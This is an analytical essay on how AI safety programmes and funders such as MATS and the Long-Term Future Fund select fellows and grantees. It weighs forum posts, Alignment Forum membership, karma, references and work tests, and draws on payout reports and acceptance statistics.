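Some employers see months of a person's work before they hire. Anthropic reports that over 35 per cent of its past fellows joined the company full time to work on AI safety. Fellows in a MATS stream run by Anthropic mentors also often move on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. By then, their mentors have watched them choose experiments, fix mistakes and respond to criticism. An old forum post can add little to that, so it would have helped mainly earlier, when they applied for the fellowship.

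### Writing samples, forum posts and work tests

A forum post can serve as a writing sample. An applicant who sends a private essay controls everything the selector sees, but a link to a LessWrong post also leads to the author's other posts and to the comments, where the selector can see whether the author answers good objections. A work test gives the selector only the answer to a set task, though an interview about it sometimes follows.

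| | Forum post | Private writing sample | Work test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | The author | The applicant, who also chooses which text to send | Usually the selector |
| Possible help | Unlimited, though collaborators may be named | Unlimited and often invisible | Limited by the rules, but hard to police remotely |
| Comparability between applicants | Low | Low | High if everyone does the same task |
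| What else the selector can see | Other posts and replies to comments | Only what the applicant adds | Usually nothing |

A candidate's choice of topic can be informative, because picking a question that is both important and answerable is a large part of research. A test with a fixed question doesn't measure that skill, which may be why Nanda let candidates choose their own problem. This made their work harder to compare, since some may have picked easier problems than others, but the shared time limit restored some comparability.

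Letting applicants choose which text to send can also favour a weaker writer who has written more. Suppose one writer has ten posts, each with a 10 per cent chance of being good, and another has a single post with a 50 per cent chance. If the quality of each post is independent of the others, the weaker writer has a 65 per cent chance of having at least one good post to send (1 − 0.9^10), compared with 50 per cent for the stronger writer. In a single work test of similar difficulty, their chances of producing a good piece would be 10 and 50 per cent. On a public forum, a selector who had time could correct for this by reading the weaker writer's other nine posts.

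It is harder to allow for help an author received, since friends may have rewritten half of an impressive essay, and language models can now do the same. MATS bars applicants from using language models to write any part of the application unless a test or form explicitly permits it, and may disqualify those who do. Nanda encouraged candidates to use language models in his 2025 task, because he wanted to see how they would really work as researchers. Under either rule, all candidates have the same instructions, but a selector comparing two old posts may not know what tools or help either author had.

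Work tests have drawbacks too. An applicant who does a ten-hour task for each of five employers spends fifty hours on work that only those employers may read, while one post can go to all five. People with full-time jobs or children may not have fifty hours to spare, although it helps when employers pay for the test, as GovAI does. A short test also shows little about whether someone will persist with a question for months when nobody has asked them to. A series of posts that follows one problem through failed experiments is better evidence of that, particularly if the author says who helped and which parts they did themselves.

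## Alignment Forum membership and karma as credentials

A selector who has no time to read an applicant's posts can still check how other people received them. The applicant may be an Alignment Forum member, have had a post promoted there, or have earned a lot of karma. Different people award these for different reasons, though all three can look like marks of approval from the same community.

### What membership certifies

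Membership is mainly a position of trust. Members can promote other people's work, and their votes determine a post's Alignment Forum karma, so the administrators have to trust a member's judgement of other people's research as well as the member's own writing. According to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify, "even if you are doing really great work". The forum is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work.

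In the LessWrong thread *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator described three ways he expected people to become members. They could write good LessWrong comments that members promoted, have a name he already recognised for good alignment work, or attend an event whose participants the team thought should be members. He planned to read a candidate's comments and ask whether he would reliably promote comments like them, but found it hard to say what made a comment good enough. One new member had to ask why the forum had approved him. Two of the three routes don't require forum writing, so membership isn't proof of a strong posting record.

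The team said in 2021 that membership would not grow quickly, and the rules in the FAQ were still the same in August 2026. But the team's estimate of 50 to 100 members may be out of date, because the field has grown a great deal since then. As the field grew, a LessWrong administrator raised the possibility of renaming the Alignment Forum, closing it and leaving others to fill the gap, or starting a broader forum. He also said he was much more interested in interpretability posts by people who had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's early essays on rationality, though he accepted that people could learn the same skills elsewhere. Membership may therefore partly reflect how well someone fits the forum's intellectual culture.

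### The 2021 dispute

Peter Hase, a doctoral student working on interpretability, found these rules hard to learn from outside. Between August 2020 and April 2021, he wrote a review of the field with Owen Shen, who was already a member. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), Hase says he applied to join three times during this period and never received a reply. He added details about his research and doctorate in the second application, and explained in the third that he was working with a member.

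In December, Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it to the Alignment Forum. Shen and Hase instead published it directly on the Alignment Forum from Shen's account. Hase learned only a week before publication that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. He was listed as an author but could not answer comments on the Alignment Forum, so Shen did. When Shen later asked whether the review had changed anything, a moderator said they would not make Hase a member. It then emerged that nobody on the team was responsible for admitting people.

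Hase did not object to a high bar, but he complained that he could get an answer only through a friend and that the team had not published its standards. He thought the forum was losing useful contributors, and that other AI researchers who found it closed to them would take safety less seriously. He also worried that sending people through LessWrong tied AI safety to the rationality community and its public controversies. He didn't want his review to appear only on LessWrong, which he thought most newcomers would see as a site about rationality.

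A LessWrong administrator apologised and agreed that the process was confusing. He said the team did not answer applications individually but considered them when it next invited people. He saw members as more like curators than authors, and said most people with posts on the Alignment Forum were not members. He also said that Hase could have messaged the team through the site's chat button, and that it usually replied within 24 hours. Co-authors could not reply because of a bug, which he promised to fix.

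He defended restricting membership. When the team was setting up the forum, almost all the researchers it consulted said they would not want to take part in an open one. He wrote that for them, the forum's closed nature was "almost the full value-add". He rejected trial memberships because they would take too much of the moderators' time and shut out people who failed. Anyone could still comment on LessWrong, where a good comment on an Alignment Forum post would usually be promoted to the forum within a day.

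The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of access. The administrator thought it was much easier to join the discussion through LessWrong than through a journal, which is probably true for someone without a university post. Hase already knew how to submit to academic venues, and said that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting his post onto the forum. The researchers' wish for a filtered venue justifies the high bar, but it doesn't explain why the team left applicants without an answer or an account of what it was looking for.

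Hase's worry about personal connections also had some basis, since an applicant without a friend among the members would not have had even the slow answers he got. His own connection did not work very well, though. The administrator later explained that Shen had written on Facebook Messenger to a colleague, who treated the requests as an informal chat among friends. Hase would probably have had a faster answer through the chat button, but he didn't know it existed, and Shen had forgotten about it.

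The team had by then decided that Hase did not meet the bar, although the administrator called the review great. Hase would probably need more highly relevant papers or excellent references to qualify. The administrator also admitted that the team might have a blind spot for interpretability, because much of the work appeared in computer science journals he had not followed closely. This possible blind spot is a serious weakness in membership as a credential. Someone hiring an interpretability researcher in 2021 could have learned more by reading Hase's papers and calling his referees than by asking whether he was a member.

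A researcher who had helped design the forum defended high standards in the discussion but conceded that they were opaque. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, but he thought this was "not working very well at all". In August 2021 the team introduced the review queue for non-members' submissions. Hase had argued in the thread that even a one-sentence reason for a rejection was better than none, and the new queue provided at least that. Non-members could now reliably get an answer about a particular post, but the change did not lower the bar for membership.

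### What a promoted post shows

Getting a post promoted to the Alignment Forum is much easier than becoming a member. Promotion is evidence about one piece of work rather than the author's general judgement, but a list of someone's promoted posts can still be a poor guide to their research.

In 2019 a LessWrong user who was not an Alignment Forum member complained that the selection of his writing on the Forum seemed haphazard. It included his comparison of decision theories but left out posts he considered more relevant, including one on iterative approaches to alignment. He worried that readers would draw the wrong conclusion about his alignment work from his profile there. He asked the team to explain the selection or give him more control over it, and otherwise to remove everything of his from the site.

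At the time, eight people could move a non-member's post to the Alignment Forum, while other members could only suggest one. One user asked whether all the moderators had read and rejected his posts that were missing from the forum, or had simply not noticed them. He was told that the second was more likely. One person who could promote posts admitted to doing so "pretty haphazardly" and wasn't sure they had ever promoted a post they hadn't known about before publication. Authors who showed drafts to people who could promote posts may therefore have had a better chance than equally good authors who did not.

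All members can now promote posts, but in the 2021 discussion the administrator said that a few members did almost all the promoting. One member reported having promoted occasional comments but never another person's post. The August 2021 reforms helped authors who submit their work directly. A hiring manager or grantmaker still cannot tell from a profile whether an unpromoted post was rejected, overlooked or never submitted.

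Promotion also depends on a post's subject. During the forum's open beta, the team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see different kinds of writing, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical alignment research scored 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2, but typical forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive scored 2.2. A grantmaker should therefore expect few promoted posts from a forecaster, even if the forecasts are good.

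| Mark of approval | Who awards it | What it applies to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Administrators, usually once several members like the person's work | A person | Depends partly on references and on which fields the administrators follow |
| Promoted post | A member or an administrator | One post or comment | Good work can go unnoticed |
| Alignment Forum karma | Members, by voting | Posts, comments and users | Few people can vote |
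| LessWrong karma | Users of both sites, by voting | Posts, comments and users | Favours writing with wide appeal |

### Whether karma tracks research quality

The main LessWrong score combines votes from both sites, so a technical post competes with essays that far more people can follow. A commenter made the same point about the EA Forum, which has a similar voting system, in *Forum karma overrates some posts*. Karma there measures appeal to the whole audience, so a post that interests only part of it will score lower. An alignment proof that 40 specialists admire could easily earn less karma than a readable essay on productivity.

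High karma doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah warned against relying on karma alone and listed EA Forum and LessWrong posts that he thought had reasoning problems. His list shows that voters make mistakes, but not how often.

The closest thing to a test is LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on posts from an earlier year after they have had time to see which ones held up. Users compared these votes with karma for about 74 nominated posts from 2018 and found a correlation of 0.355, as reported in *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*. The correlation rose to 0.425 without one post that voters had apparently marked down because of its author. If the relationship is roughly linear, karma accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in review scores with that post included and 18 per cent without it.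 Karma was therefore some guide to later opinion, but posts with similar karma could receive very different review scores.

One user thought the relationship was fairly steady up to about 150 karma and much less clear after that. Perhaps popular posts attracted more votes because they were already popular and stayed on the front page longer. If so, the difference between 20 and 120 karma is more informative about a post than the difference between 200 and 300. But the first user was judging from a scatterplot, and another user saw a good correlation throughout, except for three outliers at the top.

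These figures could overstate how well karma tracks quality. Many of the same people probably voted both times, and they were more likely to have read the posts with high karma. But the comparison included only posts that users had nominated as worth reviewing, and leaving out the weakest posts usually lowers a correlation. Karma may therefore be better at separating poor posts from decent ones than at ranking the good ones.

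The review votes are an imperfect measure of quality. Posts received only about 10 to 20 votes on average, and one user spent 465 of their 500 points voting down a single post. Another participant worried that people were partly ranking posts by prestige. In the following year's vote, reported in *2019 Review*, 88 people took part. The moderators gave more weight to the 61 who had at least 1,000 karma, so the review wasn't an independent check on karma.

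Alignment Forum karma may be a better guide for selectors who care about technical research, because only members' votes count towards it. When someone separated out the votes of Alignment Forum users in the 2018 review, a technical alignment post moved up into the top ten overall. This fits the idea that specialists value work a wider audience passes over, but it does not show that they were right. Nobody in that discussion compared either score with blind expert ratings or later citations. In *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, a member of the LessWrong team later asked researchers to use the annual review as a stopgap, because alignment work still lacked a proper review process.

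A low score is also hard to interpret without reading the post. One LessWrong user listed several AI posts that he thought deserved more attention. Another user replied that one was bad and that its author did not seem to understand the arguments for AI risk. The first user withdrew that example but kept defending another. Voters seem to have been right to ignore the first post but may have overlooked the second.

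### Whether selectors count any of this

The LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund, MATS, Constellation and GovAI do not say in their published calls and guidance that they count Alignment Forum membership or karma. Another funder or employer might count them, and an individual selector could be impressed by either without saying so. This is most likely at Lightcone Commons, whose founder also runs the forums. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the platform's evaluators, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that it is open to any non-profit, company or individual.

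Membership cannot have been a normal requirement for funding, because there were too few members. The LTFF funded 263 applications in the year to March 2023, but the upper estimate for membership is 100. Some of those grants were for work outside AI safety, but many members already had research jobs and would not have needed a grant.

Karma does not seem to have been necessary for a grant either. After the LTFF's August 2019 grant round, a reader remarked in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* that, as far as they knew, most recipients of its recent grants for independent AI safety research had little or no online presence. The recipients may have written under other names or shared work privately, but a fund that relied heavily on karma would probably not have chosen so many people without a visible record.

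In 2019, Ozzie Gooen, who was building forecasting software, told the Long-Term Future Fund that his short-term measures of progress included user activity and upvotes on LessWrong. He was also getting feedback from researchers and hoped to set up more formal evaluations later. The fund recommended a $70,000 grant. In his published reasons, Habryka mentioned Gooen's earlier software, his judgement in conversation and his habit of writing up his ideas for others to build on, but not the upvotes. Gooen was using upvotes to gauge interest in his project, which is a more modest use than treating them as proof of the quality of his research.

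## Reasons for grants in payout reports

The Long-Term Future Fund published the fullest set of reasons for grants in April 2019, when it recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 and explained each one. Habryka wrote 15 of the explanations, several at length. He acknowledged that some grants had supporting arguments that were easier to defend in public, but said he had tried to give the reasons that really drove his decisions. The recommendations still had to pass checks by the Centre for Effective Altruism. A later list of payments, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), has 21 grantees and a total of $875,150.

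### Posts, endorsements and conversations in April 2019

Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science, received $30,000 to spend more time on alignment research. Habryka's reasons for the grant began with how Turner had entered the field. On LessWrong, Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks useful for alignment and asked readers what he should study. He wrote up his own ideas early, sought criticism and soon made new contributions to research on impact measures, which try to define how much an AI agent changes its surroundings so that designers can limit those changes. Habryka wanted many other people to follow the same path.

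But Habryka thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. Others whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's work. He wrote that without their endorsement, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size.

The posts persuaded Habryka that Turner's way of working was good, but not that impact measures were worth funding. This is stricter than the model Wentworth later attributed to Habryka, in which either visible writing or a trusted reference would usually be enough. Habryka doesn't say how the endorsers knew Turner's work. If they had read it on LessWrong, the posts helped Turner both directly and through the endorsements.

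Tegan McCaslin also received $30,000, for research on AI forecasting and strategy. She had recently left AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and had been part of the network of people working on existential risk for several years. Habryka argued that it was cheaper to help someone who had already shown trustworthiness and skill find a new place than to bring in an outsider. He also thought good researchers needed money to live on between jobs. He had read a little of her work and found one post's method "quite exciting", but said this brief assessment was not why he recommended the grant.

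If she asked for another grant in six months to focus on solo research, he would want to know more and would spend much more time reading her output and talking with her. She received a second grant, of $40,000, that November, in a round for which Habryka wrote all the explanations. Her public work seems to have mattered little to the first decision, but she had reason to expect a closer reading for the second.

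Alex Zhu, another fund manager, recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who were trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. He said that all three had promising research directions and that he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with them. He had co-founded a software company with Srinivasan, who managed its engineers for two years. For Girardo, he also cited a recommendation from a MIRI researcher. He mentioned no posts by any of them, and left it to MIRI researchers to assess the quality of their work later.

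Those conversations gave Zhu much of what a good post might have, since he could hear how each man reasoned and ask questions. But he could judge people this way only if they already talked with him. A stranger could have offered an essay and some careful replies to comments, if Zhu had been willing to read them.

Habryka was more hesitant about the $20,000 granted to Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house. He had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence that clearly showed Flexman's judgement and competence. Good public writing might have supplied that evidence. Habryka recommended the grant anyway, because he had a good impression of Flexman and because a researcher who wanted to work with Flexman strongly recommended him.

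He felt least confident about the smallest grant, $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning and AI safety before a doctorate. He wrote that with slightly more time he would probably have talked with Lummis more in person, which suggests he would have addressed his doubts through conversation rather than by reading more of Lummis's writing.

Habryka used forum writing in some decisions about non-research projects. Before recommending $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow, he read the team's account of it on LessWrong and concluded that they were good at running events and staying solvent. In discussing the application from Jacob L., who was building a forecasting platform for AI researchers, he mentioned some of Jacob's thoughtful LessWrong essays and a conference Jacob had helped direct. However, he had not assessed that application in detail, because two other organisations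 had already investigated it.

In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, the reader who noticed how few of the fund's recent recipients had an online presence also said they would most like to fund people who left interesting posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong. They named five, including Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, and one of the five replied that he had been curious about the same thing. Wentworth received $30,000 from the fund that November, and by 2021 Hubinger was one of its managers. The reader had evidently spotted people the fund would come to value, though this does not show that the fund found them through the forum.

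### When posts carried more weight

The clearest case of a grant made because of posts came two years later. *July 2021*, a payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, explains 18 grants, including $80,000 for Alex Flint to continue independent research on optimisation, knowledge and agency. Flint had worked alone for about a year. Habryka thought Flint's work was among the best by independent researchers and listed specific posts he admired.

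Habryka valued Flint's posts because they clarified vague problems and exposed the assumptions behind them. He thought Flint sometimes lost something important in the process, but that this was also useful because it showed where the important part lay. To judge this, he must have read the posts as research. He cited no reference, degree or karma score in support of the grant. The posts were a sample of the work the grant would fund, and they seem to have been enough.

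It is less clear how much forum writing mattered in Adam Shimi's case. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), Adam Gleave explained a grant of $60,000 for Shimi to spend a year on independent alignment research. He wrote that Shimi had published a number of posts on the Alignment Forum since finishing a doctorate in computer science, and that he particularly liked one reviewing the literature on goal-directed behaviour. But Shimi had also been working with Hubinger since mid-2020. Hubinger stayed out of the vote and the final discussion, though his colleagues still knew that he had chosen to work with Shimi. The post, the doctorate and the collaboration were all reasons to fund Shimi, and the explanation doesn't show which mattered most.

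A missing write-up made another July 2021 grant harder to assess. Joe Collman, whom the fund had already supported twice, was studying debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. Gleave credited him with finding a new problem in the method and thought his latest idea looked promising, but could not assess it fully because there was no detailed write-up. Publishing one would have helped Gleave even if nobody else had read it. He recommended $35,000 and warned that he would give more weight to concrete output if Collman applied again.

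In the same round, Hubinger said he was probably most excited about the $150,000 grant to Nick Hay, who would build environments to test whether AI systems could learn to fit in with a group. He cited Hay's machine learning doctorate at Berkeley, Hay's advisers and the project's novelty, but did not mention any posts. An applicant with a strong academic record could therefore win both a grant and a manager's enthusiasm without a visible presence on the forums.

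By 2023, Habryka was relying more on his own assessment of Turner. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a further $220,000 for Turner's research over the next year. Habryka still disagreed with the directions Turner chose, but he thought Turner had done high-quality work within them and often contributed usefully to online discussions and private conversations. Turner had found more of interest in these areas than Habryka expected, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong.

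Four years earlier, he had needed other researchers' endorsements to overcome the same kind of disagreement. This time he cited none, but he could draw on years of Turner's work, some of which the fund had paid for. Perhaps a long public record can eventually replace references, though few first-time applicants have one.

The fund also gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of how learning systems could be made safe. Habryka had read relatively little of the central work, which he found technically dense. He relied on positive references and on her contributions to other online discussions, which he thought showed a deep understanding of alignment. Comments can be useful evidence here because a grantmaker may be able to judge someone's reply to a familiar argument even when that person's main research is too technical for the grantmaker to assess.

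A team of four who had begun a project at MATS applied for $167,480 to develop a method for detecting dishonesty in AI models. The application was not very specific, but Thomas Larsen found several proposed extensions in the team's LessWrong post. He thought these were reasonable to try but not amazing. Strong references from Wentworth and another researcher made him "a lot more excited" and did more than the post to persuade him that the team could do the work.

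### Counting the stated reasons

These cases could give a misleading picture, because a grant is easier to notice when its explanation mentions posts. The table below therefore covers every explained grant to individuals for AI safety research in four sets of explanations: April 2019, July 2021, April 2023, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The counts come from applying a fixed rule to each explanation, not from the fund.

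The rule includes named individuals and small teams, AI strategy research and doctorates on AI safety. It leaves out organisations, events, videos, podcasts, master's fees and self-study. A reason counts if the manager mentions it in the recipient's favour, even in passing, so one grant can have several. Statements quoted from an application do not count, and neither does anything the manager said was not a reason. The categories are:

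- **Forum writing:** posts, or contributions to online discussions.
- **Other past work:** papers, research results, and write-ups whose place of publication the manager does not give.
- **References:** another person's favourable judgement, including a researcher's choice of collaborator if the manager relied on it.
- **Acquaintance:** contact with the manager beyond an interview for the grant.
- **Background:** degrees, jobs and experience, but not the degree that the grant supports.

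| Recipient and period | Manager who wrote the reasons | Forum writing | Other past work | References | Acquaintance | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avin, 2019 | Wage | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kunapuli, 2019 | Zhu | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Srinivasan, 2019 | Zhu | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Girardo, 2019 | Zhu | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Turner, 2019 | Habryka | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
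| McCaslin, 2019 | Habryka | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Hay, 2021 | Hubinger | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Englander, 2021 | Hubinger | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Bernardi, 2021 | Hubinger | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Krasheninnikov, 2021 | Gleave | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Sandbrink, 2021 | Gleave | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Collman, 2021 | Gleave | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Flint, 2021 | Habryka | Yes | – | – | – | – |
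| Turner, 2022–23 | Habryka | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Kosoy, 2022–23 | Habryka | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Hänni and three others, 2022–23 | Larsen | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Bloom, 2022–23 | Larsen | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Clymer, 2023–24 | Zhang | – | – | – | – | – |
| Smith, 2023–24 | Zhang | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Thiergart and MacDiarmid, 2023–24 | Zhang | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| **Total of 20** | | **6** | **8** | **7** | **4** | **8** |

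Managers mentioned forum writing for 6 of the 20 grants, about as often as references and slightly less often than other work or background. They also cited references in support of three of the six. Forum writing was the only evidence about the recipients themselves for just two grants, one to Flint and one to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid.

Some of the coding is debatable. Habryka mentioned Kosoy's and Turner's contributions to online discussions in 2023 without naming a forum, and leaving them out would reduce the count from six to four. Larsen praised Joseph Bloom's write-up of an experiment without saying where it appeared, and counting it as a forum post would raise the total by one. Zhang did not clearly separate the reasons for Logan Smith's grant from its results, so the table counts published results as past work.

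Managers differed widely in how often they cited forum writing. Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation, cited it for four of the five grants he explained, or two of the five on the strictest reading of the debatable cases. The other managers cited it for two of their fifteen. These numbers are small, and the fund may have assigned Habryka more applicants who wrote on the forum, but they suggest that the value of a post at the LTFF depended a great deal on who handled the application.

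According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. They thought one manager's excitement predicted occasional great successes better than mild approval from everyone. An applicant whose posts strongly impressed one manager would therefore have had a better chance of a grant than one whose posts all the managers found respectable.

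Caleb Parikh, an LTFF manager, cited public writing in support of two grants that are not in the table because they paid for a new organisation and a workshop. He liked Jeffrey Ladish's public writing on AI risk, and noted that Robert Long had written a lot about AI consciousness on his own blog. When Parikh set out the LTFF's eligibility criteria in 2023, he said applicants could show skill through previous experience, credentials or a remarkable application. He did not list posts separately, though a good one might count as experience.

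### Grants that paid for posts

Some grants paid for future posts rather than past ones. In February 2023, the LTFF gave Liam Carroll $8,000 to spend six weeks publishing a series of blog posts explaining a mathematical theory of learning to computer scientists. Simon Skade received $35,625 to study independently for three months while publishing what he learned. An anonymous recipient got $14,019 for three months of research and articles on language models and alignment.

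These grants do not show that the recipients had an audience or had posted before. They are evidence that applying for a grant to write is reasonable, but not that posting first would improve an applicant's chances.

Thiergart and MacDiarmid's $40,000 grant belongs partly in both groups. They had already described in LessWrong posts how to steer a language model by changing its internal activity while it runs. The fund thought the research in the posts was good but did not expect the posts to reach or convince academics in their original form, so it paid for outside writers to help turn the research into academic papers. Zhang and colleagues hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous and draw in more machine-learning researchers. Two preprints followed, though as far as Zhang knew, neither had appeared in a journal or at a conference by the time of the report.

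Most LTFF grants have only a one-line entry, which describes the project but not why the fund chose the person. Wentworth's $180,000 grant of September 2022 is listed as a year's stipend for research on "applications of natural abstraction", his theory of how different minds come to use similar concepts. Hobbhahn received $30,103 in February 2022 for "Research on AI safety". Both men wrote publicly, but the entries don't show whether their posts helped or the fund relied entirely on references.

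Even a detailed entry can omit a post's role in a grant. The March 2023 grant list describes a $115,411 payment to Turner and his team as funding for a research project on controlling the motivations of an AI system, with no mention of a post. Habryka, explaining Turner's other grant, describes this payment as a grant for the team's post on steering vectors.

Manifund is a possible second source, because it lets people called regrantors decide how to spend a budget, and their tastes may differ from those of LTFF managers. Its list of regrantors' largest recent grants includes $100,000 in bridge funding for Lyptus Research in April 2026, $15,000 for an alignment residency in October 2025 and $13,000 for a history of ideas about the future in May 2026. Like the LTFF's one-line entries, the list gives each grant's purpose, amount and date without the regrantor's reasons. It shows that regrantors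 fund unusual intellectual work as well as organisations, but not whether they found any recipient through the recipient's writing.

### What the explanations leave out

LTFF managers explained a much smaller share of their grants as the fund grew.

| Period | Grants in the report | Grants with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 23 | 23 |
| July 2021 | 18 | 18 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | 15 |
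| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | 6 |

The share of grants with explanations fell from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent and then about 4 per cent, but the explanations did not clearly become shorter. Zhu wrote only a few paragraphs on each of his grants in 2019, and the Long-Term Future Fund already called its explanations "short" that November. The six explanations published in 2024 still ran to several paragraphs each. Zhang chose those grants for their interest and variety, and warned that they were probably unrepresentative of the average grant and certainly of the marginal one. The later explanations are therefore a poor guide for borderline applicants, whom one good post might help most.

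Grantees' requests for privacy also limit what the reports show. In 2021 the fund made public reports optional for grantees. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers 34 grantees, two of whom asked for no public report. Fifty-two grantees made the same request in the sixteen months to April 2023. In the following eleven months, 13 asked for no report and another 25 asked for anonymity. A grant that depended on well-known posts may be especially hard to describe anonymously, because naming the posts would identify the author.

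The content of an explanation also depends on who wrote it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), as in the April round, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the reasons, and their length depended partly on how much time that manager had. Colleagues who voted for the same grant may have had different reasons. In 2024 Zhang wrote all six explanations himself and had each grant's main investigator review them, so they are partly second-hand accounts of other people's judgement.

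Managers also had reasons to be tactful, since they showed each explanation to the grantee before publication and considered the grantee's preferences when deciding what to include. Saying that someone's posts were insightful is easier than saying that the manager knew them socially or found the proposal only slightly better than the alternatives. Habryka's candour about Flexman and McCaslin suggests that he often resisted this pressure, but readers cannot check how often others did. If managers did omit or soften awkward reasons, the table probably overstates the role of public work and understates that of acquaintance.

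The largest gap in the reports concerns rejected applicants. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications and published no individual reasons for rejecting the other 666. Zhang has described cases where the fund declined a project that looked good at first, often because of surprising private information. An excellent forum post would not have changed the decision in those cases.

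## Statistics on who is selected and who does well

MATS admitted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it took open applications. It admitted 15 per cent of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure is a share of everyone who submitted the first stage. The rate among people who completed every stage was about 7 per cent, which probably explains why MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 per cent.

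MATS had a place for one in three applicants in 2022 and one in 23 in summer 2025, so the experience of someone who got in with a few blog posts in 2022 is a poor guide for today's applicants. But competition has probably increased less than these figures suggest, because MATS has also made it easier to apply. According to *Applying to MATS* (2026), most people could finish the shortened application for summer 2026 in an hour or two. Some of them might never have completed a longer one.

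Overall rates also hide large differences between mentors. In winter 2023–24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 per cent of their applicants. Some of this variation may come from differences between their applicants, so the range doesn't measure how much one person's chances would have changed with a different mentor.

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60 per cent of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, and in another cohort 75 per cent did. Their mentors judged that 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. The fellows' surveys don't show why employers rejected anyone, or whether fellows thought a good forum post would help.

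### An unsigned analysis of MATS applicants

Much more detailed figures come from the unsigned analysis that describes MATS's first central review. It is dated 10 May 2026, covers cohorts 6 to 10 (summer 2024 to summer 2026), and recommends changes to the next selection round. It is on a public web page but reads like an internal document, and it is unclear who wrote it or whether MATS meant to publish it. Its technical notes refer to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did at least some of the work.

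MATS's public pages do not mention the analysis, but they support its outline of the selection process. For winter 2027, MATS describes a general application, followed by central evaluations and then mentor review. Some of the analysis's numbers also fit MATS's own acceptance rate of about 7 per cent. The analysis counts 1,454 completed applications for cohort 8 (summer 2025), which at that rate would give about 100 fellows, and it has mentor ratings for 106.

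The data are therefore probably genuine, but the interpretation is sometimes careless. For example, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but its table shows that share falling from 44 to 35 per cent. The findings are best treated as clues that need support from other evidence. None of them measures forum posts separately.

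The process had three stages. In the first, applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second, language models scored the remaining applications against rubrics. Only those who passed went on to the streams for the third stage. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026.

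| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Had a test, an interview or other serious attention from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The largest cut came before mentors reviewed applications. On the empirical track, the score that decided who went further was 50 per cent research skills, 35 per cent technical execution and 15 per cent soft skills. Research close to the applicant's chosen streams counted in full towards the research score, while distant work counted at 60 per cent. A post about a relevant experiment could presumably raise the research score.

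It is less clear whether anyone read such a post at this stage. According to *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, a language model sorted applicants' skills into three levels using the text of their CVs and descriptions of their experience. The highest level required strong evidence, such as publications or leadership. If the model did not open links, it had only the applicant's description of a post, so the post would have counted only as a credential.

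### What predicted being ranked by a stream

The analysis uses a statistic called AUC, short for "area under the curve", to measure how well a score separates two groups. If the groups are applicants whom at least one stream ranked and applicants whom no stream ranked, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

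Applicants had to say which kinds of AI safety activity they had done, such as courses, research programmes and work for organisations. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds had an AUC of only 0.525, which means it would pick the right applicant in about 525 of 1,000 random pairs, compared with 500 for a coin toss. Years of involvement had a somewhat higher AUC, 0.597, among the 1,235 applicants who gave a usable answer.

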